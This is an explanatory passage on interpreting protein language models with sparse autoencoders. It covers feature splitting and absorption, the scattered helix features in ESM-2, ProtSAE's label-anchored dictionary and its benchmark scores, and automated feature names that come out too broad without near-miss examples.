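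Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features in larger dictionaries, but the effect of dictionary size is harder to interpret because they emphasise counts. For example, if a dictionary doubled from 4,000 to 8,000 features and family-specific features rose from 400 to 800, their share would still be 10%. The mix of activation patterns, such as single residues, regular intervals and long stretches, stayed largely the same as dictionaries grew.

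Allowing fewer active features per residue also produced more family-specific ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that these features may carry the most important signals for reconstruction. Absorption could also contribute, since a sparse dictionary activates fewer features when it combines general and specific information. They note that their type of autoencoder may be more prone to absorption.

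In a sparse autoencoder trained on ESM-2's representations, researchers found no single feature for alpha helices in general. Some features were active at the start of a helix, some only on buried helices, and others only on helices of a certain length. Yet in most layers, a probe that combined all the features predicted secondary structure better than a probe on ESM-2's own representations. The information behind the helix label is therefore present in the autoencoder, spread over many features.

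In layer 4, the feature that contributed most to predicting helices detected proline, which often occurs at their ends. Adams and colleagues conclude that early layers lack generic features for secondary structure. If so, the mismatch with "helix" in these layers probably starts in the language model, whereas in later layers the autoencoder may be splitting a more general feature.

Some categories may not suit a sparse autoencoder at all. The LessWrong post *weird features in protein llms the gram lens* examined a mostly helical protein in ESM-C and found that every seventh residue, or about every two turns of the helix, had a distinctive representation. The post suggests that this repeating pattern defines the helix, rather than one direction shared by all its residues. If so, an autoencoder that processes residues separately would have no single "helix" direction to find. This was observed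 in only one protein, but it would help explain why helix features are so varied.

### Building the labels into the dictionary

*ProtSAE* avoids the search for matching features by reserving some of the dictionary for curated labels from the start. Its developers trained it on the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2, using Gene Ontology terms, which describe what proteins do and where in the cell they do it. In separate experiments they used metal-binding sites. Each label has one feature, and the remaining features are free to represent anything else. The loss is

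$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{annot}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}} + \lambda_{\text{axiom}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second penalises a set of classifiers for predicting the labels incorrectly. The third encodes known relations between labels, such as one being a subclass of another, as constraints on the classifiers' weights.

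In ProtSAE, each labelled feature detects its label using the same direction as the label's classifier. The reconstruction error can make the feature stronger or weaker, but it can't change that direction. When the classifier gives a label a probability above 50%, ProtSAE also raises that label's feature to at least the average activation of the free features.

The developers compared how well ProtSAE, other autoencoders and an ordinary linear probe predict protein function. The scores below are averages over three sets of Gene Ontology terms.

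| Method | Best F-score over thresholds | Area under precision-recall curve | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary autoencoder | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on ESM-2 | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

ProtSAE did much better than the ordinary autoencoders and about as well as the probe. But the ordinary autoencoders were surprisingly weak, since guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Adams and colleagues found that probes on ordinary autoencoder features were about as accurate as probes on ESM-2 itself. They used different tasks and a smaller model, so the results don't contradict each other, but ProtSAE's advantage might shrink against better-tuned autoencoders.

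ProtSAE's training procedure produces the match between a feature and its label, so the match is weak evidence about ESM-2's own categories. Like a successful probe, it shows that the label can be recovered from ESM-2's representations. ProtSAE reorganises only the dictionary and leaves ESM-2 unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on labels reorganises the language model.

Two of the developers' observations suggest that reconstruction alone would not have produced these features. When they let the reconstruction error change the classifiers' directions, reconstruction improved slightly but the AUC fell sharply, so the directions that best predict the labels are evidently not the ones that best reconstruct the representations. They also found that reconstruction tended to rely on the free features, so they added the rule that raises the labelled ones.

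None of this makes the features less useful for prediction or steering. A biologist who wants to increase zinc binding needs a feature that reliably affects zinc binding, whether or not ESM-2 itself groups proteins that way. In a test on seven concepts, the developers hid half of each sequence's residues and had ESM-2 fill them in, with and without raising the relevant feature. Raising it made the predicted structures more similar to those of natural proteins with the chosen function.

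### Names that are too broad

Even a well-isolated feature can get the wrong name. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows (2025) search for a one-token name for a feature. They use a language model to classify whether each word in a text fits a candidate name, then adjust the name until these classifications match the feature's activations.

The naming method was tested on artificial features whose correct names were known. One feature was active only on words for mammals, but the method named it "animal". The training batches contained equal numbers of words that activated the feature and words that didn't, and very few of the words that didn't were names of other animals.

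Suppose that other animals make up 1% of the inactive words. The name "animal" then correctly classifies every mammal and 99% of the other words, so it is 99.5% accurate overall. "Mammal" would be only half a percentage point better. The method also favours names to which a language model assigns high probability, and this could easily outweigh the difference. If other animals made up 40% of the inactive words, the accuracy of "animal" would fall to 80%. When Schulz and Fallows added many more non-mammals, the method produced "mamm", the beginning of "mammal".

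This is one case with an artificial feature, but a language model asked to describe a feature from examples could make the same mistake. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes a project in which Claude named protein features by comparing them with known properties such as function and family. If the only beta barrels among the examples for Simon and Zou's feature 1503 were those of TonB-dependent receptors, "beta barrel" would predict its activations as well as the more specific name. Testing the name on more proteins like these wouldn't reveal the error.

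The examples used to name a feature therefore need to include near misses, which fit the broader name but don't activate the feature. For each of the four ATPase features, these would be residues from the same domain that don't activate it. Without them, all four features could be named "ATPase domain".
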